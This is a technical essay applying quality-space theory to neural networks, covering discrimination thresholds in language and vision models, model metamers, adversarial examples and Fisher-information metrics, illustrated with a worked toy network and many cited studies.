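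Rounding is a less useful limit on which inputs a network can tell apart, because in language models it is much too fine to make the outputs for different inputs equal. When Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of three models to 4-bit numbers, no two prompts tested gave the same final state, and the smallest distance between final states grew. Rounding can matter more at the input. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025), a study of 45 vision models, reports that rounding errors in ordinary 8-bit images are often larger than the smallest differences people can detect. A threshold measured with such images may reflect the file format more than the network.

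Experimenters usually find a deterministic network's discrimination limit by varying the stimuli. They show the network many pairs that differ by the same amount in the property of interest, and it gets some pairs right and others wrong. Repeating this for different amounts gives a smooth curve of success against difference, although nothing in the network is random. The resulting threshold, for example a 10 percent difference in quantity, applies to the property and not to any two particular stimuli. This is compatible with quality-space theory, because its space orders perceptible properties, and many stimuli can share one property.

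### Four ways of asking

Psychophysicists have several ways to test whether an observer can tell two things apart, and researchers now put the same tasks to models.

- In a **same–different** task, the observer says whether two stimuli are the same.
- In a **forced choice**, she says which of two stimuli has more of some property.
- In an **odd-one-out** task, she picks the stimulus that differs from the rest.
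- For a **similarity rating**, she gives a number for how alike two stimuli seem.

Forced-choice, same–different and odd-one-out tasks can give different scores even when the network doesn't change. An observer who sees one sampled answer per stimulus scores 61 percent in a forced choice between A and C. She scores only 52 percent in a same–different task where half the trials repeat a stimulus and half pair A with C. Her best strategy there is to say "different" when the answers disagree, but two answers to A disagree more often (39 percent of the time) than an answer to A and an answer to C (29 percent). In an odd-one-out task with three stimuli she scores 37 percent, where guessing would give 33. All these figures follow from the same two probabilities, so a researcher who knows how each task works can recover the same underlying sensitivity from any of them. This kind of task dependence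 is inconvenient, but it doesn't threaten the idea of a single space.

The problem is worse when the network does the comparing itself, because the question is then part of the input and changes the computation. The network in the worked example takes one stimulus at a time, but a vision-language model can take two pictures and a question and answer in text. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) gave forced choices about quantity to two language models of 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama and Mistral. When the quantities came in different formats, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Llama chose the larger 78.5 percent of the time and Mistral 74.8 percent. On plain pairs of digits, Llama scored 99.9 percent and Mistral exactly 50, because Mistral chose by the position of the options rather than by the numbers.

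Cacioli infers that Mistral's training never gave it a working way to compare magnitudes. That seems too strong, because both models scored above 97 percent on digit comparisons in a separate experiment in the same study. More likely, Mistral can compare digits, but one question format hid this ability.

Young and colleagues describe a quality space as representing all the discriminations that an individual can make. On that reading, two stimuli count as discriminable if the individual can tell them apart on at least one fair task, so one failed prompt is weak evidence that they aren't. A researcher who tries a hundred wordings will find some that beat chance by luck, so a successful prompt has to succeed again on new stimuli. Scores below chance can also be evidence of discrimination. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tested commercial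 models such as GPT-4o on same–different, multiple-option and yes/no tasks, and all the models scored below chance on the same two shape-matching tests. A model that is reliably wrong still responds differently to the different stimuli, so by definition it discriminates between them.

A language model's similarity ratings may be quite accurate about human color space and still reveal nothing about a color space of the model's own. Cacioli cites 2023 work by Marjieh and colleagues showing that language models can predict human sensory judgments in six modalities. A model trained only on text could rate crimson as close to scarlet because people have written about both, even if it couldn't tell any two patches of color apart.

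### Thresholds measured in models

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) comes closest to a classical JND experiment. It trained a vision network to judge which of two charts showed the stronger correlation. It simulated 100 participants by giving the network a new set of charts each time, with 400 pairs for each starting level of correlation, and set the JND at the usual 75 percent success rate. The network's JNDs were close to the human averages. The simulated participants differ only in which charts they saw, so the spread among them reflects differences between charts, not differences between perceivers.

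Cacioli measured each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference an observer needs to tell two magnitudes apart. Human values for number run from about 0.10 to 0.25. Llama (0.201) and a third model, Qwen (0.179), fall within that range, while Mistral (0.529) is well above it. The estimates are rough, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.039 to 0.360 for Llama and 0.037 to 1.533 for Qwen. Llama also picked the larger quantity 75 percent of the time when it was only 5 percent larger, so its estimate of 0.201 must depend a good deal on the correction for position bias and on how the curve was fitted.

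Llama and Mistral scored at chance on durations and distances (47 to 50 percent), although their activations arranged those magnitudes in the same orderly way as numbers. The questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at telling the magnitudes apart. Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit version that could have settled this.

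Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the contrast sensitivity of eight open vision-language models as if they were human participants. They showed each model patches of filtered noise, from coarse to fine, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked in 25 different wordings whether it could see a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time. The models' curves of sensitivity against fineness correlated with the human curve at 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Some models' answers changed a good deal when only the wording changed.

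Their method has the advantage of requiring no assumption about distances inside the model, which they criticize in earlier work as imposing a "potentially unnatural metric". Its weakness is that it relies on a yes/no question. A model that tends to say "yes" will have a lower threshold than one that detects patterns equally well but says "yes" less readily, and their fitted curve assumes that no model ever says "yes" to a blank patch. Some of the variation between wordings could therefore reflect how readily the model says "yes". A forced choice between a patterned patch and a blank one would have separated this tendency from the ability to detect the pattern.

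There is less work on color discrimination in models' outputs. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compares more than 50 vision models with human color-discrimination thresholds, using similarities between the models' internal states. This tests whether one internal measure resembles human color vision, but it doesn't establish which colors the models can tell apart.

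### The encoder and the whole model

Many vision-language models have a vision encoder that turns the image into activations, a projector that translates these for a language model, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the information available from the encoder with the whole model's answers. They took four vision encoders, each already paired with the same language model without changes to the encoder's weights, and gave the encoder alone and the whole model the same visual tasks. To get an answer from an encoder alone, they usually compared its activations by cosine similarity and chose the best match. They also ran the whole model with a blank image.

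The results for one encoder, DINOv2, are typical.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching point among four, in another view of a scene | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Pick the odd object out of three or four | 60% | 32% | 31% |

On the first and last tasks, the whole model did no better with the picture than without it. Averaged over the four encoders, the loss was 45.5 percentage points on point matching and 21.7 on depth.

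Fu and colleagues then examined the language model's activations layer by layer. The visual information generally survived into the late layers, though it dropped sharply at the final layer for a few tasks. Adding trained adjustments to the prompt helped only slightly, so poor wording was not the main problem. When they trained each component separately on 5,000 examples per task, training the language model usually helped most. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information that is easily available to it.

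Other studies have found similar results. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that simple classifiers trained on the encoders of two small models solved tasks about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47 percent accuracy, although the models themselves answered such questions badly. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues used probes to sort the errors of two models by cause. They estimate that the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence but failed to use it in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent.

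The encoder seems to support many discriminations that the whole model does not make, so its quality space depends on whose discriminations count. A quality space belongs to a particular perceiver, and an encoder inside a chatbot distinguishes nothing by itself. The 82 percent comes from the encoder together with the comparison that Fu and colleagues performed on its activations. The chatbot contains no such comparison, or at least doesn't use it. If an image-search program ran the same encoder and ranked pictures by cosine similarity, the program would make those discriminations and have the finer quality space. Two perceivers can therefore share identical weights and have different quality spaces.

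The whole model's discriminations can include more than its chosen answers. Rosenthal accepts the discriminations that people make while they believe they are guessing, and a visual difference too small to change a model's chosen answer might still shift the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A model that scores at chance could therefore have a finer quality space than its score suggests.

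Training can close the gap. According to *DepthLM*, a vision-language model can reach expert-level accuracy at judging depth after training on text answers alone, with no change to its architecture. Young and colleagues treat perceptual learning in people as enlarging or refining the space of qualities. To be consistent, we should say that training gave the model a finer space, not that it revealed one that was already there. A whole model can also do better than you would expect from examining its parts separately. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), researchers weakened the processing in the vision encoders of three models and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

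Answering through language probably changes the shape of the space as well as how fine its distinctions are. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did substantially better with things that have names than with things that do not, even where probes showed that the activations held enough information in both cases. The paper proposes that the models match visual items by their verbal labels. If so, two shapes with different names would lie far apart in such a model's quality space, while two nameless shapes that differ just as much would lie close together or even coincide.

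## Different inputs that a network treats as the same

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like a yellow light of a single wavelength. The eye has three types of color sensor, and each signals only how strongly it responds overall, so two lights that produce the same three responses look identical. These pairs are the original metamers. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) cites them as the evidence that human color vision relies on three types of sensor.

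Suppose we describe a light by its intensity at 31 wavelengths, one every 10 nanometers from 400 to 700. The eye reduces these 31 numbers to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing the eye's responses, as long as no intensity falls below zero. Lights that differ only in these ways share one place in the perceiver's quality space.

An image classifier must also give many different images exactly the same output, because there are far more possible images than possible outputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, while 1,000 output probabilities stored as 32-bit numbers take up only 32,000. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to prompts, not images.

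### Metamers of a layer and of the output

Two different inputs are model metamers at a chosen layer of a network if they produce the same activation there. They are metamers for the output if the network gives each answer the same probability for both inputs. Getting the same label is not enough, because a network may label two photographs "dog" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and someone who sees enough of its answers to each can tell the photographs apart.

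In the worked network, A and B are metamers for the output but not for the hidden layer, where their activations are (1, 1) and (1, 9).

A discrimination class is a set of stimuli that are all metamers of one another. Exact equality is transitive, so every stimulus falls into exactly one class. In the worked example, the network's output has two classes, one containing A and B and the other containing C. Its hidden layer has three, one for each stimulus.

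*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of directions in which a class of inputs with the same output extends. The paper studies networks whose inputs are graphs (nodes with features and links between them), but the formula applies to any smooth layer. If the input has *d* numbers, the class extends in *d* − *r* directions around a given input, where *r* is the rank of the Jacobian at that input. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output number changes with each input number, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which small input changes can affect the output.

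For the read-out of the worked network, *d* is 2. At A, the probability of "yes" rises at a rate of about 0.2 with the first hidden unit's activation and does not change with the second's, so *r* is 1. The class of A is therefore a line, the vertical one through A and B. If the weight on the second unit were 0.001 instead of zero, the class would still be a line, but slightly tilted. At a height of 9 it would pass through (0.992, 9), just missing B at (1, 9). A very small weight can therefore determine whether two stimuli share a class.

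Output classes agree with the network's discriminations by construction, since they separate exactly the stimuli that an observer with unlimited answers from the network could tell apart. The classes of a hidden layer may also separate stimuli that the output merges, as with A and B. But if the whole computation passes through that layer, its classes cannot merge stimuli that the output separates.

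Classes also do better than distances on the rewriting test. Dividing the weights into the second hidden unit by ten made B the nearest neighbor of A, but it leaves the three stimuli in three classes. Deleting that unit also changes none of the network's answers, but it merges A with B in the hidden layer. So rescaling doesn't change a hidden layer's classes but removing an unused unit can, and neither changes the output's classes.

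### Merged inputs and skip connections

In a strictly layered network, each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation alone. If two inputs produce the same activation at one layer, they also produce the same activation at every later layer and the same output. A class of inputs that share an activation can therefore grow from one layer to the next, but it cannot split.

Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its result. If a block replaces negative numbers with zero, inputs of −1 and −3 both become 0 inside it. The skip connection then adds the original numbers back, giving −1 and −3, so later layers can respond to them differently. A match inside the block therefore doesn't show that the network treats the inputs as the same.

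Researchers avoid the problem by matching activations only where the branches rejoin. In a language model this isn't enough, because each later layer also uses the states of earlier words. Two prompts can have the same state at the last word in a middle layer and still lead to different answers, so a full match requires the same states at every word.

### Searching for a metamer

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed the standard five-step method for finding metamers in trained networks.

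1. Choose a reference, such as a photograph of a dog, run the network on it, and record the activation *A* at the chosen layer.
2. Start a second image as random noise.
3. Run the network on the second image, record its activation *A′*, and compute the mismatch, which is the length of *A* − *A′* divided by the length of *A*.
4. Work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the mismatch, and move all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it. The network's weights stay fixed.
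5. Repeat. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps for each image and halved the maximum step size every 3,000.

This is gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, applied to the input instead. Each run finds only one member of the class, and which one depends on where it starts. For example, if a layer has a single unit that adds two pixels, and the reference image is (3, 1), the unit outputs 4 and the class contains every pair of pixels that sums to 4. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both pixels equally and stops at (2, 2). Starting from (0, 2), it stops at (1, 3).

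Some researchers add a prior, a penalty that steers the search toward images that look natural. One example is a smoothness penalty, which discourages large differences between neighboring pixels. In the two-pixel case it would lead to (2, 2) from any start, which makes the result tidier but hides most of the class. Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main experiments to learn which inputs the network itself treats as the same. When they added a smoothness penalty for one network, people recognized its metamers more often, but the activations tended to match less well.

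Gradient descent also never reaches an exact match, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activation matched the reference better than any of a million random pairs from the training data matched each other, on three measures. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the reference, and very few images passed the first check but failed this one.

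A more basic problem is that the mismatch weights every unit equally. In the worked network, a search for a hidden-layer metamer of A might stop at (2, 1) or at (1, 2). The mismatch is 71 percent in both cases, but (2, 1) raises the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.88, while (1, 2) leaves it unchanged. The choice of measure doesn't matter for an exact match, because every measure gives zero, but a search that ends in an approximate match relies on straight-line distance between activations, which is one of the candidates the tests are supposed to evaluate.

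Despite these difficulties, a single close match that looks nothing like the reference is good evidence that the class extends that far. The search cannot establish where the class ends, though, because the optimizer may fail to find metamers that exist.

### Showing a network's metamers to people

Feather and colleagues generated metamers from successive layers of ten vision networks. Five were standard object recognizers, most of them among the best available predictors of activity in the brain's visual areas, and five were trained on larger collections of images. The metamers were matched to 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane. In each experiment, about twenty people saw images for 0.3 seconds each and chose the category from 16 icons. Feather and colleagues also tested two networks that recognize spoken words. In those experiments, participants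 heard two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each from a list of 793.

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by guessing | 6% | 0.1% |
| People on natural stimuli (laboratory pilot) | 89% | 86% |
| People on metamers from early layers | high | high |
| People on metamers from the latest layers | near chance | far below natural speech |
| The network on its own metamers | as good as on natural stimuli | high |

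Many of the late-layer metamers looked or sounded like noise, and people's wrong guesses about the images showed no reliable pattern. The network, however, gave the noise-like image nearly the same late activation and the same label as the photograph of the dog, although no person would confuse the two.

Choosing an icon tests recognition, but a quality space needs a test of discrimination. Feather and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a person asked whether two images are the same can use any difference, including ones irrelevant to naming objects, while the networks were trained on a single task. Almost every network would therefore fail a same–different test. They add that anyone who cannot recognize a metamer could distinguish it from the original photograph, so a network that fails the recognition test would also fail the discrimination test. A network that passes the recognition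 test could still fail the discrimination test. A network that copied its input unchanged would also pass the recognition test perfectly, even though it treats no two different inputs as the same.

In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) ran discrimination tests on twelve people, who kept their eyes on the center of a screen while images appeared to the side for a tenth of a second. With metamers from an ordinary network, they told the synthetic image from the original almost perfectly, however far to the side the images appeared. They were near chance at telling apart two metamers that had started from different noise. So the network treated the original and both metamers as the same, but people could reliably distinguish only the original from the metamers.

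The results were different for a network trained adversarially, that is, on images slightly altered to fool it. People found its metamers harder to tell from the originals the further the images appeared from the center of their vision, until performance was close to chance. A network's classes may therefore resemble those of one part of human vision and not another, since even one person's classes vary with where she is looking.

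### Classes that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues tested several explanations for the mismatch between networks and people. Training without labels did not remove it, and neither did training on images that make a network rely more on shape than texture. Adversarial training reduced it considerably, but people still found metamers generated from late layers harder to recognize than natural images.

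Other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers from an ordinary network, and the metamers they did recognize tended to be the ones that people recognized too. Much of what a network treats as the same is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. Two networks can learn the same labels for the same photographs and still sort unusual images into quite different classes.

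Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, used this finding to look for what networks have in common. They adjusted one image against several networks in turn, ten steps at a time, until it was a near-metamer for all of them. An ensemble of four convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, produced recognizable metamers even at 80 percent of the networks' depth, where single networks did not. Four ordinary vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, did not produce recognizable metamers at that depth. A group of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks rather than people, relying on the earlier finding that network and human recognition are correlated.

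An ensemble metamer is an image that several networks all treat as the same as a reference image, so it is a poor guide to the quality space of any one of them. It leaves out the images that only one network treats as the same, which are what make that network a different perceiver from the others. Those images matter even if nobody would show them to a network outside a laboratory, because a quality space is supposed to cover every discrimination an individual can make. A researcher who tested only natural photographs might conclude that a network had nearly the same quality space as ours, even though it treats as the same a great many images that we would place far apart.

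The same pattern appears beyond sight and hearing. Xu and colleagues could greatly alter the links or node features in a graph while a graph network's inner activations stayed nearly the same. Changes to the design and training of these networks reduced the effect without removing it. Xu and colleagues describe the networks as falling short of human-like invariance, but this is harder to assess here because people don't ordinarily perceive graphs with hundreds of features per node. Xu and colleagues used the cosine similarity of the features as a stand-in.

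Feather and colleagues also raise the possibility that each person merges some inputs that other people tell apart. Nobody can test this with the search they ran on networks, because it needs access to every activation. They doubt that people do this, because modest engineering changes reduced such peculiar merging in networks, which suggests that a recognition system doesn't need it. They also suggest that brains may merge less than networks do. A brain could represent the word it hears and the person speaking along separate directions, and ignore the speaker only when it has to name the word. If that is right, a single-task network's output classes will generally be coarser than a person's.

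### What the classes leave open

Discrimination classes determine which stimuli share a place in a space, but not the order of the places or the distances between them. If a stimulus D with a first-unit value of 6 is added to the worked example, the network answers "yes" to it with a probability of 0.998, and the output classes are A with B, C alone, and D alone. A second network that answered "yes" to C with a probability of 0.998 and to D with a probability of 0.95 would have the same classes, but D would be nearer to A than C is, the reverse of the first network.

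Color matching has the same limitation. Matches show that three numbers suffice to describe a color, but we could stretch or mix those numbers in countless ways without changing any match. We need just-noticeable differences (JNDs) to establish which colors are close.

Approximate matches, unlike exact ones, aren't transitive, as with the lights at 580, 581.5 and 583 nanometers. In the searches for metamers, two images can each be within the permitted error of the same photograph but up to twice that far from each other, so images that researchers call metamers of one photograph need not be metamers of one another.

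The light at 581.5 nanometers matches both of the other lights, but they don't match each other, so it lies between them. These overlapping matches prevent a division into tidy classes, but they show which inputs lie between others. Exact classes can't show this because they never overlap. A space with distances has to come from cases where telling inputs apart is difficult, not from cases where it is impossible.

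Kamao and colleagues explore this region in people. They alter a photograph step by step along directions that they derive from an adversarially trained network. They follow three components from each of three layers both ways, which gives 18 directions. After each alteration, the participant sees two images and then judges which of them a third image matches. Her answers determine the size of the next alteration, so the method converges on the point where she begins to notice the change. The network only provides the directions, so its metamers don't have to match hers.

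People were less sensitive to changes along directions from the network's early layer than along those from later layers. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network's early processing is less like ours than its later processing, the reverse of what the recognition experiments suggest. The comparison depends on their unit of change, the spread of each component across 1,000 natural images. A different unit could make the early directions look more noticeable, so the results are more reliable as measurements of human thresholds than as a ranking of the network's layers.

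### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input whose pixels have been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to move it to a different place in the network's space and alter the network's answer. It is the converse of a late-layer metamer, which lies far from its reference in pixels but has the same place in the network's space.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose a network adds up all 150,528 numbers in an image, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function. If the total is −3, the probability is 0.05. Suppose every number then changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file allows, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change adds 0.00004 to the total, but together they add 5.9, and the probability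 rises to 0.95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.015. Real networks are not this simple, but they too respond far more to carefully chosen changes than to random ones.

Quality-space theory can easily accommodate this. A network that reliably answers "dog" to one image and "truck" to the other discriminates between them, so they have separate places in its quality space even though they share a place in ours.

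A network can resist adversarial examples, meaning that it doesn't separate inputs that people treat as the same, and still have metamers that people can't recognize, because it merges inputs that people tell apart. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found no significant correlation between how well each resisted attack and how well people recognized its final-layer metamers (0.31, with a *p*-value of 0.099). They also compared two variants of one network that resisted attack equally well, and people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

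An attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a cat until the activation it produces at some layer nearly matches that of a particular picture of a dog. The altered picture is then a metamer of the original cat picture for a person, and close to a metamer of the dog picture for that layer.

Classes alone cannot identify an adversarial pair, because any two photographs that the network tells apart also fall into different classes. The pair is unusual because such a small change in the input changes the output so much. In the calculation above, the probability rises by 0.9 when each number changes by 1/255. A measure of nearness has to reflect that rate of change, for small changes in every direction.

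## Fisher information as a measure of small differences

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much a network's output responds to a small change in an activation. It determines how many answers an observer would need to see before noticing the change.

### From a small step to a detectable change

Suppose an experimenter changes the activation at some layer by a small step δ, a list with one number per unit, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The network ends in a softmax, which exponentiates the score for each possible answer (its logit) and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The effect of the step on the answers follows in four stages.

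1. The step changes the logits by about *J*δ, where *J* is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer's units.
2. The logarithm of an answer's probability then changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all the answers, weighted by their probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect.
3. An answer is evidence about which activation produced it to the extent that its log-probability differs between the two. Fisher information is the average square of that difference, which by stage 2 is the variance of the logit changes. In matrix form this is (*J*δ)ᵀ*S*(*J*δ), with *S* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ. Here *S* is a table with a row and a column for each answer. Its diagonal entries are *p*(1 − *p*) for each answer's probability *p*, and every other entry is minus the product of two answers' probabilities.
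4. Collecting the terms gives δᵀ*G*δ, where

*G* = *J*ᵀ*SJ*

The matrix *G* is a pullback metric on the layer, and the length of a step δ is the square root of δᵀ*G*δ. An observer who collects *n* answers to each of two stimuli reaches 75 percent correct in a forced choice when this length times √*n* is about 0.95. So the metric gives the size of a just-noticeable difference (JND) in every direction, provided *n* is large enough for chance variation to average out.

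Squaring changes in log-probability gives a distance that, unlike the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, isn't affected by random variation that carries no information about the stimulus. Suppose the worked network answered "yeah" instead of "yes" half the time, at random and whatever the stimulus. The straight-line distance between the probabilities for A and C would fall from 0.31 to 0.27, but their Fisher distance wouldn't change. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, appeals to a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov that generalizes this point. Fisher's is the only Riemannian metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is unaffected by any transformation that preserves the statistical information. A Riemannian metric gives a length to each small step at each point,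 so that longer distances come from adding up steps along a path.

The theorem settles how to measure differences between output distributions, but any reason for building a quality space from those distributions has to come from the theory.

### The worked network

In the worked network, the logit for "yes" equals the first hidden unit and the logit for "no" is fixed at zero, so the only nonzero entry in the matrix *G* is *p*(1 − *p*), for steps along the first unit. This entry is 0.197 at A, where *p* is 0.731, and 0.045 at C, where *p* is 0.953. The metric is zero everywhere along the second unit.

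With 100 answers to each stimulus, the just-noticeable difference (JND) in the first unit is about 0.22 at A and 0.45 at C. The network discriminates more finely near A because its answers there are less certain, and a small change in activation alters them more.

To get from A to C we have to add up many small steps, each measured with the metric at its own location. For two answers the sum has a simple formula. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "yes" at the two ends, the length of the path is

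2 |arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*q*|

This gives a path length of 0.65 from A to C and 0 from A to B. For an observer with 100 answers to each stimulus, those lengths are about seven JNDs and zero JNDs. With ten answers to each, the path length predicts that she will tell A from C 93 percent of the time, and the exact figure is 92 percent. With one answer to each, the prediction is 68 percent and the exact figure is 61 percent. The gap is larger because the approximation is inaccurate with so few answers.

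Distances of this kind do well on the rewriting test. If we double the first unit's values and halve its outgoing weight, the metric at A falls to 0.049, a quarter of its original value, but the gap between A and C doubles from 2 to 4. These changes cancel, so the path length is still 0.65. Dividing the second unit's values by ten also leaves the path length unchanged, because differences along that direction have zero length. The same cancellation occurs for any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates that the later weights undo.

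The metric also does well on the use test, since it gives a direction in the hidden layer nonzero length only if moving along it changes the answers. It passes the match test for small differences almost by definition, as long as the observer sees sampled answers.

The entry *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, where the network is undecided, and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. A classifier's space will therefore be stretched at the borders between its categories and squeezed inside them, which some will find odd. Stimulus D, with a first-unit value of 6, is 3 units from C in the hidden layer but only 0.34 from it by path length, about half the path length between A and C. Two very different photographs that both get "dog" with near certainty will be almost in the same place. A defender of quality-space theory should accept this, because someone who saw only the network's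 answers would find those photographs very hard to tell apart.

### Most and least noticeable distortions

Vision scientists mostly use a simpler version of the metric. They treat the activation at some layer as if it had bell-shaped random noise with the same spread on every unit. A small change to the image is then easier to detect the further it moves the activation relative to the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the metric becomes *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* is now the Jacobian of the map from the image to the noisy layer. The length of a small image change is the straight-line distance it moves the activation at that layer.

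Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used Fisher information to compare networks with people in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. For a given photograph, they used the metric to find the distortion to which a layer responds most and the one, of equal size in pixel values, to which it responds least. The full matrix is too big to store because it has a row and a column for every pixel. They therefore found the first distortion by starting from random noise, multiplying it by the matrix, rescaling the result, and repeating until it stopped changing. A similar procedure gave the second. The predicted threshold for a distortion is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. If one eigenvalue is 100 times another, the distortion with the smaller eigenvalue should need ten times the amplitude for an observer to see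 it.

They then measured human observers' thresholds. On each trial, a person saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the more distorted one. Each distortion was tested in 120 trials, and the threshold was the amplitude at which people were right 75 percent of the time. If a layer resembles human vision, people should detect its most noticeable distortion at a very low amplitude and its least noticeable one only at a high amplitude.

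In a test with six photographs and ten observers, early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects, predicted human thresholds for noticing distortions better than its deeper layers did. People easily saw the distortions that the deeper layers predicted would be most noticeable, but they could generally see the ones predicted to be least noticeable easily too. Deep layers hardly respond to some changes that are obvious to us, which agrees with the results of later searches for late-layer metamers.

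Berardino and colleagues also trained several models to predict people's ratings of how distorted an image looked. On images held back from training, three models' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.86. These were a general-purpose network with 436,908 adjustable parameters, a reweighted VGG16, and a model of early visual processing with only 12 adjustable parameters. When they repeated the threshold experiment with 19 observers, the 12-parameter model predicted human thresholds much better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16.

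Three models had nearly the same correlation with human ratings but differed considerably in which small changes they were sensitive to. Quality-space theory is built on small changes, so the match test can mislead when applied loosely.

The mismatch with people counts against these layers only as models of human vision, not as the networks' own spaces.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the method to sets of networks. Comparing *N* networks by Berardino's method takes 2*N* distortions for each photograph, and comparing them in pairs takes a number that grows with the square of *N*. Their method uses two distortions however many networks there are, chosen so that the networks differ as much as possible in their relative sensitivity to the two. Specifically, it maximizes the variance, across networks, of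 the logarithm of the ratio of each network's sensitivities to the two distortions. If human thresholds for each new pair eliminated half of the remaining networks, narrowing 16 networks to one would take about eight distortions instead of 32.

They computed these pairs on 100 photographs for several layers in each of two older image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in the busy, textured parts of an image, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas such as a plain wall or sky. The difference held across the photographs and in three newly trained copies of each network. Adding one of the distortions to an image could change one network's label for it without changing the other's.

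Networks trained to rely more on shape than texture still separated by architecture, but when Feather and colleagues included adversarially trained versions, the networks separated by type of training instead. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth changes of color or shading around objects.

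AlexNet and ResNet50 learned the same labels from the same photographs, but they are sensitive to different small changes in an image. Researchers usually compare networks using photographs that are very different from one another, which is the wrong scale for detecting this. Feather and colleagues didn't measure human thresholds for their distortions, so it remains open which network is closer to human perception. They also point out that the sensitivities they computed hold only for small changes to each photograph and that the Gaussian noise is an assumption.

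### The metric in language models

Several papers apply the same metric to language models, mostly to control them. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studied the final layer, where the activation feeds directly into the softmax, and left the intermediate layers for future research. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the metric on a model's hidden states as a pullback through the softmax, and requires every direction along the surface where those states lie to have nonzero length. The worked network fails that condition, which is an advantage here because the zero length along the second unit puts A and B in the same place.

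In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carried the metric back to the intermediate layers for use in steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to an activation to change what a model does. They looked for the step that produces a wanted change with the least disturbance to everything else, for example making "runs" likelier than "run" while leaving unrelated predictions alone. Given the metric, this step has an exact formula. The most widely used steering methods instead treat a step of a given length as equally disruptive in every direction.

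Wang and colleagues compared their Fisher method with a version that measures steps by straight-line distance. When both versions had made the wanted change to the same degree, the straight-line version disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The Fisher version did better in 80, 70 and 87 percent of cases respectively. So equal straight-line steps have unequal effects on what a real model predicts. The evidence covers only three kinds of verb ending, and the straight-line version did better in a fair number of cases, perhaps because steering takes steps too large for a metric that describes small ones. In the two larger models, Wang and colleagues also had to approximate the metric because computing it exactly would have taken too long.

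For a small step, half of δᵀ*G*δ should equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly we can tell from sampled answers which of two distributions they came from. Picozzi tested this by nudging activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models from six families, making 99 measurements. The ratio of the measured to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is much less accurate for large steps. Using the metric at A, it predicts a divergence of 0.39 between A and C in the worked network, but the true value is 0.27.

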